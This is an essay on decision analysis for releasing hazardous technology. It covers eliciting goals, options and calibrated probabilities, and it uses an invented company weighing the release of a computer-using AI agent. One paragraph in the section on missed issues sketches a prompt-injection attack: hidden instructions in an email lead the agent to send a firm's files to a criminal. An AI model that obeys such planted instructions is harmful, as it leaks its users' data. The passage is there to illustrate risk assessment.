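# Eliciting calibrated judgements from decision-makers before high-stakes technology releases

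## The decision, the decision-maker and the analyst

Decision analysis is a discipline for making important choices whose results are uncertain. An analyst breaks the choice into parts, asks the people concerned for the judgement needed for each part, and recombines the parts to see which option comes out best. Companies and governments have used it since the late 1950s in areas including oil exploration, drug development and radioactive waste storage.

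The release of a hazardous technology is a choice of this kind. Before a company releases one, someone has to judge how likely serious harm is and decide whether to go ahead anyway. There is seldom a long record of similar releases, so much of the probability estimate has to rest on people's judgement. Elicitation is a planned interview or group procedure for obtaining and recording that judgement. The judgement is more useful if the person who gives it is well calibrated, meaning that of the events she gives a 90% chance, about 90% happen.

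In this invented example, a company has built an AI model that can open files, fill in forms, send messages and run programs on its users' computers. The chief executive can release it to everyone, release it only to vetted customers, or not release it at all. Office workers could use the model to get through tedious forms, but criminals could use it to break into other people's systems. The head of security testing knows what the model did in the laboratory, and the sales director knows who wants to buy it, but the chief executive is the one who will answer for the release. She has hired an analyst to help her think through the decision.

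### Where the method came from

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, argued in 1926 that a probability can be a person's degree of belief, revealed by the bets they would accept. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that choices can reveal preferences in a similar way. They proved that someone whose choices between gambles obey a few rules of consistency chooses as if they gave each outcome a number, called its utility, and maximised the average utility. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage combined the two ideas, deriving both probabilities and utilities from consistent choices alone.

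Most statisticians disliked the theory that probabilities could be based on judgement. Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, recalls that his colleagues at Columbia in the 1950s were so opposed to it that he became a "closet subjectivist". At Harvard Business School he joined Robert Schlaifer, a classicist who had taught himself statistics, and they worked on managers' problems for which no sample existed. Design engineers and marketing specialists from DuPont and Ford were quite willing to give them judgemental probabilities, although sceptics had said that real experts would refuse. However, the experts' ranges were too narrow.

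Savage replied to critics who thought it wrong to build a logical structure on such material: "Better to construct a building on shifting sands than on a void." This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a bad probability that looks precise can do more damage than admitting that one doesn't know.

Ronald Howard, an engineer who taught at Stanford, gave decision analysis its name. In *Engineering Good Decisions*, Matheson (2026) recounts how a participant in a General Electric seminar asked Howard whether his teaching could help with a decision about nuclear waste. Howard said it could, and spent the night wondering how. His paper on "decision analysis" came out in 1966. Raiffa had been teaching a course under the same name since 1964 and learnt of the coincidence much later. Howard, Matheson and their group at the Stanford Research Institute went on to study whether the US government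 should seed hurricanes to weaken them, an early case of officials deciding whether to release a technology whose effects nobody could guarantee.

Howard and Matheson (1984) argue in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* that most of the work in decision analysis goes into finding the right problem and interpreting the results. They object to equating the analysis with one of its tools, the decision tree, a diagram that branches at each choice and each uncertain event. Many people still do this. Raiffa came to agree with Howard and Matheson. He says that his 1968 textbook "completely missed the boat" because he was so taken with the mathematics that he gave too little attention to how one identifies a problem, specifies objectives and generates alternatives.

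### The parts of a decision

Howard defines a decision as an irrevocable allocation of resources, and the *Handbook of Decision Analysis* adopts this definition. It implies that the chief executive decides when she gives customers access, rather than when she tells her staff that she means to release in the spring, because the company cannot return to its earlier position once customers have access.

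Options are the actions the decision-maker can choose between, and uncertain events are the things she cannot control. McNamee and Celona (2008), in *Decision Analysis for the Professional*, insist on clearly separating factors completely under the decision-maker's control from those completely outside it. For example, she can decide whether to vet customers, but not whether a vetted customer's account ends up with a thief. An outcome is the combined result of the option she chooses and how the uncertain events turn out. Even releasing nothing has uncertain outcomes, since a competitor may release a similar model the following month.

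The analysis then uses two kinds of number. The first is probability, meaning a person's degree of belief given what they know. Howard adopted the physicist Edwin Jaynes's habit of writing every probability with the state of information behind it. Two honest people who have seen different test results can therefore give different probabilities for the same harm, and both should revise their number when a new result comes in. Because a probability of harm is always somebody's belief, a release document is incomplete if it gives one without saying whose it is.

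The other number is utility, which measures how much the decision-maker wants each outcome. Give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any outcome in between, ask her to compare having it for certain with a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability q and the worst otherwise, and vary q until she no longer cares which she gets. That q is the utility of the outcome. The expected utility of an option is then the average over its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

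EU(option) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the first outcome under that option and u₁ is its utility, and so on for the other outcomes. The recommended option is the one with the highest sum.

The decision-maker should average utilities, rather than simply avoid the worst case, because of how the scale is constructed. A utility of 0.7 means "as good as a 0.7 chance of the best outcome and a 0.3 chance of the worst". If every outcome of an option is replaced with its equivalent gamble, the option becomes a single gamble between the best outcome and the worst, and her chance of getting the best is the option's expected utility. If she prefers a higher chance of the best outcome to a lower one, she has to prefer the option with the higher expected utility.

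McNamee and Celona set out the assumptions behind this as five rules. Roughly, the decision-maker must be able to rank the outcomes, name an equivalent gamble for each, accept that gamble in place of the outcome, prefer the gamble with the better chance of the better outcome, and combine chances by the ordinary laws of probability. Someone facing a possible catastrophe may well be unable to name an equivalent gamble. If she holds that nothing could justify any chance of mass death, no such gamble exists for her, and the formula cannot represent her preferences.

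Practitioners differ over how much weight to give the formula. McNamee and Celona call decision analysis normative, meaning that it describes how people should logically decide. Phillips (2025), in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, observes that real decision-makers often break the rules. He takes what he needs from the theory to build a model that is just good enough, in form and content, to resolve the problem at hand. Rex Brown (2012), in *Decision theory as an aid to private choice*, goes further. He argues that applied decision theory can represent only some of what a person knows and wants, and only imperfectly, so the most practical way to make a good choice may not involve this kind of model at all.

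Suppose the calculation favours release but the chief executive still balks. On the normative view, she may be making a mistake. Phillips and Brown give the analyst reason to check first whether the chief executive knows something the model leaves out, which seems safer when the stakes are high.

A good decision can end badly. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide that draws on the experience of transport officials, illustrates this with poker. The right play is the one with the highest probability of winning, even if that is only 51%. A player who always makes it will still lose, on average, 49 of every 100 such hands, but it would be silly to call those plays mistakes. Similarly, one release without an accident does not show that the person who approved it judged well.

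Fischhoff notes in *Human Decision Making*, a chapter for the US National Research Council, that where there is uncertainty, better decisions produce better outcomes only over the long run. It is therefore hard to prove that a decision-making method helps, and easy to be convinced by one that merely looks sensible. Looking back on the consulting boom of the 1970s, he judged that people had accepted decision analysis before there was empirical evidence that it worked. The problem is worse for large technology releases because they are rare. The decision-makers' probabilities, at least, can be checked if they also answer many smaller questions whose answers soon become known.

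### Who supplies which judgement

Three roles recur in the literature, and it is important to keep them distinct. The decision-maker has the authority to commit resources to an option and is accountable for the choice. She supplies the goals, the trade-offs between them and the attitude to risk, and makes the final decision about which options are available. The subject expert supplies beliefs about matters of fact in his field. The analyst conducts the elicitation, builds the model, does the calculations and points out answers that contradict each other, but contributes neither goals nor beliefs.

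In the invented company, the head of security testing estimates how likely criminals are to get useful work out of the model, but he is not asked whether the risk is worth taking. The chief executive may use his probability or a different one, since she has to be prepared to defend the number she bases her decision on.

Phillips's first published case illustrates these roles in a decision about product safety. The managing director of a British manufacturer wanted to redesign the firm's best-selling product, which brought in 70% of revenue and had nearly killed a user. For 11 months his board had rejected any change. Phillips interviewed the sales, finance and production managers and drew a decision tree with two options, keeping the design or changing it. The uncertain events in the tree were the arrival of a rival technology, the date the firm's own new technology would be ready, and sales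 of the new product. When the managing director saw the tree, he remembered that an earlier launch had gone badly, so Phillips added the possibility of a bad launch.

At the next meeting, board members disputed several of the probabilities and financial values, and the group tested the changes on a portable computer. The old design was the better choice only if three of the changes held at once, and no member believed all three. The board approved the new product that day.

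The story comes from the analyst himself, and we cannot know what another ordinary presentation would have achieved. Phillips also mentions, with little comment, that the managing director "guided his team to agree about the probabilities", so the man who wanted the redesign influenced the numbers that favoured it.

Analysts also find it hard to keep to their role. Phillips's rule is never to tell the client what to do, but he admits to having broken its spirit by accident. While helping a healthcare company compare imaging agents for magnetic resonance scans, he asked the experts to judge how important each criterion was for a typical patient. They then doubted that the model was of any use. He had taken the "average patient" from his work with drug regulators, who judge medicines for whole populations, whereas radiologists choose for one patient at a time. The way he put the question had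 shaped the answer, even though he had supplied no goal or probability.

Raiffa describes a less successful case, a committee on societal risk that he chaired for the National Research Council from 1980 to 1982. He says he was too involved in the substance to be both chairman and facilitator. The committee's draft of almost 700 pages had difficulty with peer review, and only a watered-down report of about 50 pages came out.

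### The elite-decision setting

Radin writes in *The Evolution of the Policy Analysis Field* that the founders of policy analysis envisioned advice as a process between two people, an idea she traces back to Machiavelli and the Indian writer Kautilya. Its modern form is the elite-decision setting, in which one or a few identified senior people make the decision, an analyst can interview them directly, and they can commit to the result.

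Phillips describes a nearly pure example from the early 1980s. Robb Wilmot, managing director of the British computer company ICL, had £200 million to spend on alternatives to mainframe computers. A few days after a group session with his colleagues, Wilmot worked through the model with Phillips, changing one assumption after another. He suddenly said that Phillips could close the computer, because he now knew what to do. Phillips never learnt what Wilmot decided. The process may have been ideal for helping Wilmot, but it was useless as a record for anyone else to examine.

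The setting rests on five assumptions:

- There is one identifiable chooser, or a handful who act as one.
- That person's authority is stable, so that whoever answers the questions will still be in charge when the choice falls due and can make it stick.
- She is candid with the analyst about what she believes and wants.
- She has time for the interviews.
- The goals she states are her own, and are the ones that ought to settle the matter.

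None of these is a safe assumption, even before we consider how large organisations decide. The managing director with the dangerous product could not commit his firm without the board. Gerald Brown, in *Guiding a path from problem to policy*, reports that analysts typically deal with three parties: a senior official who authorises the work, an intermediary they actually work with, and the operator who has to live with the solution. As for candour, Fischhoff says decision-makers at first resisted decision analysis partly because it required them to be explicit about their values and beliefs.

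The assumption about goals also raises an ethical difficulty. In a 1980 paper that Howard and Matheson reprint, Howard developed methods for a person to weigh risks to his own life. He held that only that person, or an agent the person designates, may ethically use them, and that nobody may impose a large risk on others without their consent. If a stranger uses the invented company's model to attack people's computers, those people have designated nobody. Even if an analyst draws out the chief executive's goals skilfully, their interests will count only as far as the chief executive cares about them.

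The best evidence on candour comes from Rex Brown's *Working with Policy Makers on Their Choices* (2009), which looks back on 40 years of advising policy makers on energy, the environment, foreign policy and defence, with heavy use of applied decision theory. In the cases he discusses, clients wanted help in choosing well, but they also wanted to defend what they had chosen and to sway other people's choices. Brown chose these cases for their human interest, so they are weak evidence of how common such motives are. They do show that direct access to a powerful client does not remove these motives.

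A person who answers for a dangerous release should be able to give her reasons for it, and a written analysis is a good way to do so. But when a probability will appear in that analysis, the person who states it knows that people other than the analyst will read it. Suppose the invented company's chief executive has already told investors that the model is coming. When the analyst asks her how likely serious harm is, she has a reason to give a figure low enough to show to the board, and she may do so without noticing that she has lowered it. *Policy Analysis* (Raiffa, 1982), a checklist for people who carry out such studies, has separate headings for the decision-maker's accountability, private versus public documentation, and advocacy. An analyst would do well to ask who will read the record before asking for the first number.

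## Starting from goals and options

Analysts usually leave probabilities until fairly late in the interview. They first define the decision, identify the decision-maker's objectives and create a set of alternatives, which Keeney (2021) treats as three separate steps. The decision, objectives and alternatives together make up the frame, meaning everything the decision-maker counts as part of this decision.

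The European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the European Union, chose a checklist with much the same order after a project from 2009 to 2011. According to *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis for Benefit-Risk Analysis by National Regulatory Authorities*, the checklist goes through the problem, objectives, alternatives, consequences and trade-offs before uncertainty.

### The opening questions

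The analyst begins by asking what the decision-maker has to decide, and by when. In the invented case, the chief executive says she must decide whether to launch the model in the spring. The analyst asks what would happen if she still had not decided by June. Only what she has told investors ties her to the date, so she could move it, though she would lose some credibility. It helps to know this before anyone argues about whether there is time for more tests.

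An analysis that gets this step wrong can be competent and still useless. Phillips tells of a large British organisation that paid consultants to advise it on building a new factory. The consultants interviewed key people, went away to build a model and came back with a presentation of the best course of action. The organisation later told Phillips that they had not adequately tackled the underlying problem. He brought the people concerned together, and they compared building a factory with refurbishing an existing one and with changing nothing. The answer depended on where the market for their main product was heading. After trying out different assumptions about the market, the group chose to refurbish. (This is one consultant's account of his predecessors, so it deserves a small discount.)

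Next, the analyst asks the chief executive what she takes as given. She says that the company will not retrain the model and that rivals will do as they please. After some prompting, she adds that every customer will get access on the same day, because the company has always launched that way. The analyst writes this down too, since something she takes as given may turn out to be a choice.

The next step is to set out the goals and the options, and then the uncertainties that could change the choice. To find the uncertainties, the analyst can take each option in turn and ask what could happen to make the decision-maker wish she had chosen another. Whether criminals could get useful work out of the model clearly belongs on the list, but next year's office rent doesn't, because she will pay it whatever she chooses.

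The interview rarely follows this order from start to finish. Barons (2025), in *Risk, uncertainty, decision and stakeholders*, calls the opening "soft elicitation" and describes a cycle in which discussing how the parts of a problem interact can change how the problem is defined. She also wants analysts to record the reasoning behind each judgement, because contributors decide for themselves what is relevant. A list of goals without that reasoning would be hard to challenge a year after the release.

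### Separating ends from means

The fullest statement of this approach is Keeney's 1992 book *Value-Focused Thinking*. Keeney thinks people usually approach decisions backwards, looking at the available options first and only then asking what they want. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, he defines values as principles for evaluating how desirable any alternative or consequence would be. He would start with values because alternatives matter only as means to achieve them, though he accepts that it helps to go back and forth between the two.

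Decision-makers tend to mix ends with means when they first list their goals. A fundamental objective is something the decision-maker wants for its own sake in this decision, while a means objective is something she wants only because it helps with something else. The analyst separates them by asking of each one, "Why does that matter?" If the decision-maker answers with another goal, the first was at least partly a means, and the analyst asks the same question about the new one.

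The blog post *Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018) lists three more questions to go with this one, taken from a textbook by Clemen and Reilly. "How can this objective be achieved?" leads from an end to its means. "What do you mean by that?" splits a vague objective into parts, and "Of what more general objective is this an aspect?" leads from a part to the whole.

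JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, applies the distinction to a pipeline. Reducing operating accidents is a means objective. It helps prevent deaths and environmental damage, and it keeps the pipeline running, which reduces repair costs and brings in revenue. The engineers should compare designs on deaths, damage, costs and revenue, but not on accidents as well. If they scored both accidents and deaths, a design that prevented a fatal accident would get credit twice for saving the same life.

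An analyst who keeps asking why each goal matters will eventually reach a good life for everybody, so she needs somewhere to stop. A chapter-by-chapter summary of *Value-Focused Thinking* notes that a goal that is fundamental in one decision frame can be a means in another. Revenue, for example, can be fundamental for a chief executive deciding about a release but a means for shareholders deciding what to do with their money. According to the same summary, Keeney advises matching the objectives to the options, so that the frame for an objective includes everything the decision-maker could do to affect it. If a decision-maker says she wants to protect the public from break-ins but considers only launch dates, either the goal is too broad for the frame or she has left out some options.

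### The invented case: objectives and options

The chief executive starts with four goals. She wants to launch before a rival, pass the security tests, stay on good terms with regulators and "be responsible".

The analyst asks why launching first matters. The decision-maker says that customers sign long contracts with whoever arrives first, and that without revenue the company will close. For this decision, they treat revenue net of costs as the underlying goal. Passing the security tests matters because it suggests that criminals will get little help from the model. With that help, they could carry out attacks in which people outside the company lose money or private data, or come to harm because a hospital shuts down. Good terms with regulators matter mainly because fines are expensive. Revenue net of costs already accounts for fines, so the analyst and the decision-maker take this goal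 off the list.

"Be responsible" needs the question about meaning. After some thought, she says she does not want anyone to bear a risk that the company knew about and kept quiet. The analyst then asks why the company built the model at all, and she adds the office workers, whom she had not mentioned. She now has four fundamental objectives:

- Protect people outside the company from attacks that use the model.
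- Save office workers time on tedious forms.
- Earn enough, after costs, to keep the company going.
- Tell customers and the public the truth about the risks the company knows of.

So far she has considered two options, releasing the model to everyone in the spring or not releasing it. To find others, the analyst asks what she would do if she cared about only one of the objectives. She would release it to nobody if she cared only about protecting outsiders from attacks that use the model, and to everyone tomorrow if she cared only about the office workers.

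Then the analyst asks who would gain most from the model, and who would do most of the harm. Most of the office workers have employers with a registered address and a payment history, while a criminal would rather open an account under a false name. The company could therefore keep much of the benefit and make attacks harder by checking who its customers are before giving them access. She had not thought of this option, called vetted release, because she had assumed that everyone gets access on the same day.

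They also consider a version of the model that cannot run programs. The sales director drops this option because many of the worst forms are in old software that the model can operate only by running programs, so this version would do little for the office workers. The remaining options are release to everyone, release to vetted customers and no release.

Phillips reports a similar case from a real company, where marketers loved a new product but accountants thought it too expensive to develop. The facilitator challenged them to find a way to get the product's advantages at a lower development cost. After many rounds with the model, they agreed to share the cost with an outside organisation and split the profits, an option nobody had brought to the meeting. A good new option can help more than refining a comparison of two poor ones, though more options are not always better, since someone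 has to assess each one.

### Why goals come before probabilities

The argument for this order has two premises and a conclusion:

1. For the decision at hand, a probability is worth eliciting only if some value it might take would change the choice.
2. Which values would change the choice depends on what the options are and how much the decision-maker wants each outcome.
3. So the analyst has to know the goals and options before knowing which probabilities to ask for.

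The second premise follows from the expected-utility formula. Suppose for simplicity that the chief executive can release the model to everyone or to nobody. A harmless release is the best outcome, with a utility of 1, and a release that leads to serious harm is the worst, with a utility of 0. If p is the probability of serious harm, the expected utility of releasing is 1 − p. Releasing is better when 1 − p is greater than u, the utility she assigns to not releasing.

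The head of security testing thinks that p is somewhere between 3% and 6%. If u is 0.99, she should release only if p is below 1%, so his rough range is enough to decide against release. If u is 0.90, the threshold is 10%, and the same range is enough to decide in favour. A more exact probability would not help her in either case. If u is 0.95, the threshold is 5%, which falls within his range, so it makes sense to spend a week getting a better estimate. Nobody could have known which case applied without asking her what she wants.

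By contrast, a skilled forecaster could answer a free-standing question, such as "Will criminals use AI agents to break into at least 100 companies by the end of 2027?", without knowing anything about the chief executive. But the answer might be 90% whether or not she releases her model, because criminals can use other companies' models. She needs to know how much the chance of harm differs between her options, so the analyst has to identify those options first, then ask for one probability if she releases the model to everyone, another if she vets customers and a third if she releases it to nobody.

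The big advantage of free-standing questions is that they get answers whatever the decision-maker chooses. If she chooses vetted release, nobody will find out what would have happened had she released to everyone, so nobody can score the probabilities given for that outcome. Free-standing questions are therefore better for testing how good a person's probabilities are. They can also serve many readers who face different decisions.

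The first premise is easier to dispute. A regulator may require a company to state a probability of harm regardless of what the company decides. The company's engineers may also want one to plan how closely to monitor the model after release, but that is another decision with its own options, so it does not contradict the premise. The regulator's requirement is an exception, although ideally the regulator would have some decision in mind.

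Some researchers put forecasts before goals. *DeLLMa* (2024), a method for helping language models make decisions under uncertainty, first identifies and forecasts the "pertinent" unknowns, then elicits a utility function to match the user's goals, and then picks the option with the highest expected utility. A few useless forecasts hardly matter when a computer makes them, but they matter more when they take up a busy head of security's time. A method that forecasts only the pertinent unknowns also has to start with some idea of the decision in order to identify them.

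A more serious objection is that asking about goals first makes it easier to cheat. A chief executive who knows that a 5% chance of harm would stop the release also knows that an estimate of 4% would allow it. The analyst can reduce this risk by asking the head of security testing for his probability before telling him the threshold. This keeps the threshold from influencing his estimate, but the chief executive could still adjust the one she finally adopts.

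### If the goals are not settled

The argument also assumes that the chief executive has goals to report. Fischhoff questioned this in his 1991 paper *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* One extreme view is that people have a ready answer to any clearly worded question about what they want. The opposite view is that they have only a few basic values, and have to work out what these imply when someone asks about an unfamiliar case. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic lean towards the second view in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (2012). They argue that people cannot know what they want in all possible situations, so they construct specific preferences from more basic values.

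The best evidence for this comes from studies, cited in Slovic's *The Construction of Preference*, in which methods that should give the same answer gave systematically different ones. In the standard example, people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over a bet with a small chance of a large prize. When asked how much they would sell each bet for, many put a higher price on the one they had just rejected. If they were simply reporting a settled preference, the two methods would agree.

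Few decisions are less familiar than whether to release a dangerous technology. An analyst who asks the chief executive how much revenue she would give up to prevent one serious attack may get a different trade-off from an analyst who asks how much extra revenue would make her accept one more. The value of u in the calculation would then depend partly on the analyst's choice of question, even though the analyst was supposed to contribute no goals.

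The analyst should still ask about goals first, because the usefulness of a probability depends on the decision-maker's goals even if she worked them out that morning, and leaving them until last would not make them any firmer. But the objection does undermine confidence in the point at which her choice would change. A sensible precaution is to ask about important trade-offs in at least two ways and check whether the answers favour the same option. If they do not, the analyst should tell her that the choice depends on something she has not yet decided.

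Phillips accepts much of the objection. He writes that when decision-makers feel uneasy about a problem, a close look shows that their preferences are "ill formed or absent". But he argues that a model only has to be good enough to resolve the problem, which he calls being "requisite", and does not have to capture preferences that already existed. He says the signs of a requisite model are that building it no longer gives the participants new intuitions and that the decision-maker no longer feels uneasy about what to do.

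One of the six case studies in his paper is about swine flu. In June 2009 the World Health Organization declared H1N1 a pandemic, and the European Medicines Agency had to decide how soon to approve vaccines whose trials were incomplete. Critics could say that an early approval was made without full data on safety and effectiveness, but waiting might lead to deaths that a vaccine would have prevented.

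A small team of the agency's experts built a decision tree with two options, approval at the end of September or at the end of October. The uncertain events were how serious the disease would be, how well the vaccines would work and how safe they were. Combining these gave 12 possible futures for each option. The team discussed earlier pandemics, wrote down 11 assumptions and gave probabilities for the events. They then estimated the total number of deaths and serious cases in each future. The probability-weighted average was 216,500 for September approval and 291,547 for October, so it was 75,047 lower with September approval.

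The team then varied the probabilities to see which ones affected the result. Changing the probabilities for the vaccines' safety and effectiveness reversed it only at extremes that nobody believed. The result depended more on the probability that the disease would be moderate if the agency waited until October. Waiting could be justified if this probability was above 0.84, but nobody at the first meeting thought it was that high, so they did not need to agree on the exact figure. The vaccines received approval at the end of September.

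This is a good example of how goals and options show which probability deserves attention. It is less convincing as a reply to Fischhoff, because the team avoided most of the difficulty about goals by adding deaths and serious cases into one total. Someone who thought a death much worse than a serious illness, or who worried that a rushed vaccine would damage public trust, might have reached a different figure from 0.84. The pandemic was milder than the 1918 one, and Phillips concedes that the model helped the agency only by allowing it to justify early approval.

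Another of his cases deals with disputed goals more directly. A British government committee on radioactive waste compared six ways of storing the waste with three ways of disposing of it deep underground. It asked several groups, including local governments, environmental organisations and members of the public, how much weight to give each of 26 criteria. Deep disposal came out best with every group's weights. One member of the committee, a former chair of Greenpeace in Britain, had always said that he would never allow it. When Phillips asked why he had changed his mind, he said that all the other options were worse.

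When different weights lead to the same option, it matters much less that each person's weights are shaky. But the analyst cannot count on this, and a release decision may well be close. Agreement in the committee also did not settle the matter outside it. The government accepted deep disposal in 2006 but had still not chosen a site 19 years later.

Both of Phillips's signs also depend on how the people in the room feel. A chief executive who was never uneasy about the release would show one sign of a requisite model before the analysis began. A group can run out of new intuitions because it has covered everything, or because all its members have the same blind spot. It would be unwise to stop analysing the release of a dangerous technology merely because everyone feels better.

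### Language models as analysts

Structuring a decision takes skill and time, and some researchers have tried using a language model for part of the work. *LAMDA*, short for "large language model as decision analyst", describes a method for turning ordinary text into an influence diagram, a drawing of the decisions, the uncertain events and what the decision-maker values, with arrows showing what affects what. The method prompts a language model for each element of the diagram, checks the results and has the model redo any that fail.

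To test the method, the researchers built a new set of typical decision problems under risk. The method identified the main factors and relationships effectively, and it made better decisions than language models working alone or with standard aids such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The researchers then applied it to discussions of a hypothetical pandemic by groups of disease-control experts. According to a conference talk on *LAMDA*, they also extended the method to combine opinions from several sources.

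This is promising for the clerical side of the analyst's work, such as turning a long meeting into a draft diagram. But the researchers built the test problems themselves, and a typical problem is easier than a first-of-its-kind release. Since the pandemic was hypothetical, there was no real decision to show whether the diagram would have helped. The researchers say people still need to review and refine the diagram. A diagram drawn from a meeting can show which goals came up, but someone has to ask the chief executive whether those goals are hers.

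Language models seem weaker at proposing a full set of goals. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert examined the objectives that models generated for organisational and policy decisions. Most objectives were reasonable individually, but the sets contained overlapping and inessential objectives and left out important ones. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, according to Kogod School of Business' *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality*. Both are now old, and newer models may do better.

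The procedure that Simon and Siebert recommend will probably remain useful longer than their result. According to MCI's *Where AI Ends, Human Expertise Begins*, the decision-makers first write their own list of objectives, then have the language model propose another, and merge the two. If the chief executive saw the model's list first, she might accept it because it looked complete, and neither she nor the analyst would find out which goals she would have named on her own.

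## Finding the issues a decision-maker has missed

The invented company's chief executive ended her first interview with four goals and three options. Without the analyst's questions, she would have left out the office workers and never thought of vetted release. She has probably left out other things too.

A missed issue is a goal, option or way of failing that the decision-maker did not name but would consider relevant if shown it. If she hears about a risk and decides that it has no bearing on the choice, it is not a missed issue, even if the analyst disagrees. A risk that she named but whose probability she underestimated is not one either, because a longer list of issues would not correct her estimate.

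A missing goal distorts the score of every option that affects it. Before the chief executive remembered the office workers, for example, releasing nothing looked better than it should have. A missing option doesn't change the other options' scores, but she may choose the best of a poor set. A missing way of failing usually makes the probability of harm too low, and it can also distort the comparison between options. Suppose a criminal emails an office worker a message with hidden instructions, and the model follows them while sorting the inbox and sends him the firm's files. He doesn't need an account, so checking customers' identities won't stop him. If the chief executive hasn't thought of this attack, vetted release will look safer to her than it is.

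It also matters whether anyone at the meeting could have named the issue. The head of security testing may know about hidden instructions but not have mentioned them, and a good question will bring them out. But if the weak point is a setting in a contractor's software that nobody at the meeting has seen, questioning them won't reveal it, and the analyst needs other people, records or tests. Most experiments on missed issues deal with things that people recognise as soon as they see them.

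### How much people leave out

The main evidence on missed objectives comes from *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008). In the first study, 84 full-time MBA students from eight universities on the US East Coast imagined choosing a business school, a choice they had recently made in real life. They wrote down every objective they thought relevant, on a page with 19 blank lines. They then read a master list of 28 objectives, such as "geographic location" and "availability of electives", and ticked those that mattered to them. Finally, they marked which ticked objectives matched something they had already written and ranked their top ten.

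Twenty-two students filled in the forms wrongly, which left 62. On average, these students wrote down 7.4 objectives but ticked 13.6 on the master list. Of the ticked objectives, 6.0 matched something they had written, so they had missed the other 7.6. One student in ten had not written down the objective they later ranked first, and 71% had missed at least one of their top five.

The students did remember important goals better than minor ones. On average, each student had missed 1.4 of their top five goals. If importance had made no difference, they would have missed about 2.8, because they had missed about 56% of all the goals they ticked.

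The other two studies were about choosing a weekend MBA programme for executives and a summer internship. The internship students were still making their choice, and across the studies people had from a few minutes to many days to think. They still missed roughly half of their objectives, and they rated the missed ones almost as important as those they had named. Bond and colleagues report similar results from a large high-tech firm, where one of them interviewed 12 executives about its strategy.

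"Half" may be a little high. Ticking a box takes less conviction than writing a line, and a list can make an objective seem relevant just by mentioning it. The researchers also chose not to separate fundamental objectives from means, so a student who wrote "learn finance" and later ticked "availability of electives" may have found a means to a goal she already had, rather than a new goal. Still, a person who forgets her own top objective in a choice she has already lived through is not a reliable source of a complete list, and a chief executive facing a new kind of release has less experience to draw on.

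### Why they leave it out, and what helps

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, first examined why people overlook their own objectives. They asked 94 students to list their objectives for choosing a poster, showed them a list of 36 possible ones, and then asked why they had left some out. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, 36% said they had not thought hard enough. Another 49% said they had thought too narrowly, including one who "got too focused and closed my mind around only a few things".

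People are not very good at explaining their own lapses, so these percentages are only weak evidence, but they suggest two remedies. Someone who stopped too early should try again, and someone who considered too few kinds of issue should be prompted to consider others.

Memory research gives some reason to expect both to work. Bond and colleagues cite a 1966 experiment in which Endel Tulving had two groups learn 36 words. One group reread the list every time they got stuck. The other had to get stuck three times before rereading it, yet they learnt the words in about the same time. Many words that people thought they had forgotten came back when they tried again. In other experiments, people recalled more items when they heard the names of the items' categories.

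Bond and colleagues then ran three experiments on objectives. Some participants saw sample objectives, some organised their objectives under category names, and some faced a challenge to do better, with or without a warning that they had missed important objectives. Category names and the challenge with the warning both led people to list more objectives without lowering their quality. The other approaches helped less.

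The warning mattered, probably because people who think they have finished have little reason to keep looking. An analyst can honestly give this warning to almost anyone.

### Branches that nobody misses

The classic evidence on overlooked causes of failure is a set of experiments that Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published in 1978. They used fault trees, diagrams that start with a failure and branch into its possible causes. Their tree for a car that would not start had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief, and a last branch for "all other problems". Participants estimated how often each branch was the cause. Some saw the full tree, while others saw it with three branches removed.

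People with the full tree attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems" and 39% to the starting system, ignition and mischief combined. People whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have attributed about 47% to "all other problems", but they attributed only 14%. Experienced car mechanics also allowed too little for the missing branches.

Forgetting may not explain the whole gap, because someone whose tree has no branch for the starting system could reasonably file a bad connection under "battery". But that person has still not noticed that a branch is missing. A chief executive who reads a neat list of five threats in a safety document is in much the same position as the people with the cut-down tree.

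Participants also gave a cause more weight when it appeared as two branches instead of one. Adding detail to a list can therefore change the probabilities people assign, even if it adds no new cause. If the head of security testing divides the threat that most concerns him into six parts, the analyst should expect people to give that threat a higher probability.

### Probing step by step

The analyst first has the chief executive, the head of security testing and the sales director list the issues separately. If they talk first, they will tend to look for issues in the same areas as the first speaker. She can then extend the lists in several ways.

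She can use a category checklist to tell participants where to look without saying what they might find. For goals, she can go through the groups the release affects, then ask about the first month and the fifth year, because people often consider either the near or the distant future and neglect the other. For options, she can ask who gets access, what the model can do and when each change takes effect. For failures, she can follow a request from the person who types it to the computer where it does damage, asking at each step what is supposed to stop an attack. The participants write something under each heading or give a reason for leaving it blank. The list of categories can also be incomplete, and the fault-tree experiments suggest that few people will notice what is missing.

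The analyst then tells the chief executive that most people miss about half of what matters to them, asks for five more items, and waits. Bond and colleagues suspected that asking for a specific, fairly large number would work best, because people tend to perform better with a difficult but attainable target. Some of the additions will be padding, but this wastes only a few minutes because the chief executive can cross out anything she does not think relevant.

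The third technique is the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein made popular. It goes roughly like this:

1. The analyst tells the group that a year has passed since the release and that it has been a disaster.
2. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down why.
3. They take turns reading out one reason each, until nobody has a new one.
4. The group decides which reasons to add to the model and what to change in the plan.

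A premortem makes doubts socially easier to raise. A sales director who has promised the product to customers may not want to sound disloyal by voicing doubts in an ordinary meeting, but in a premortem he would look unhelpful if he had none.

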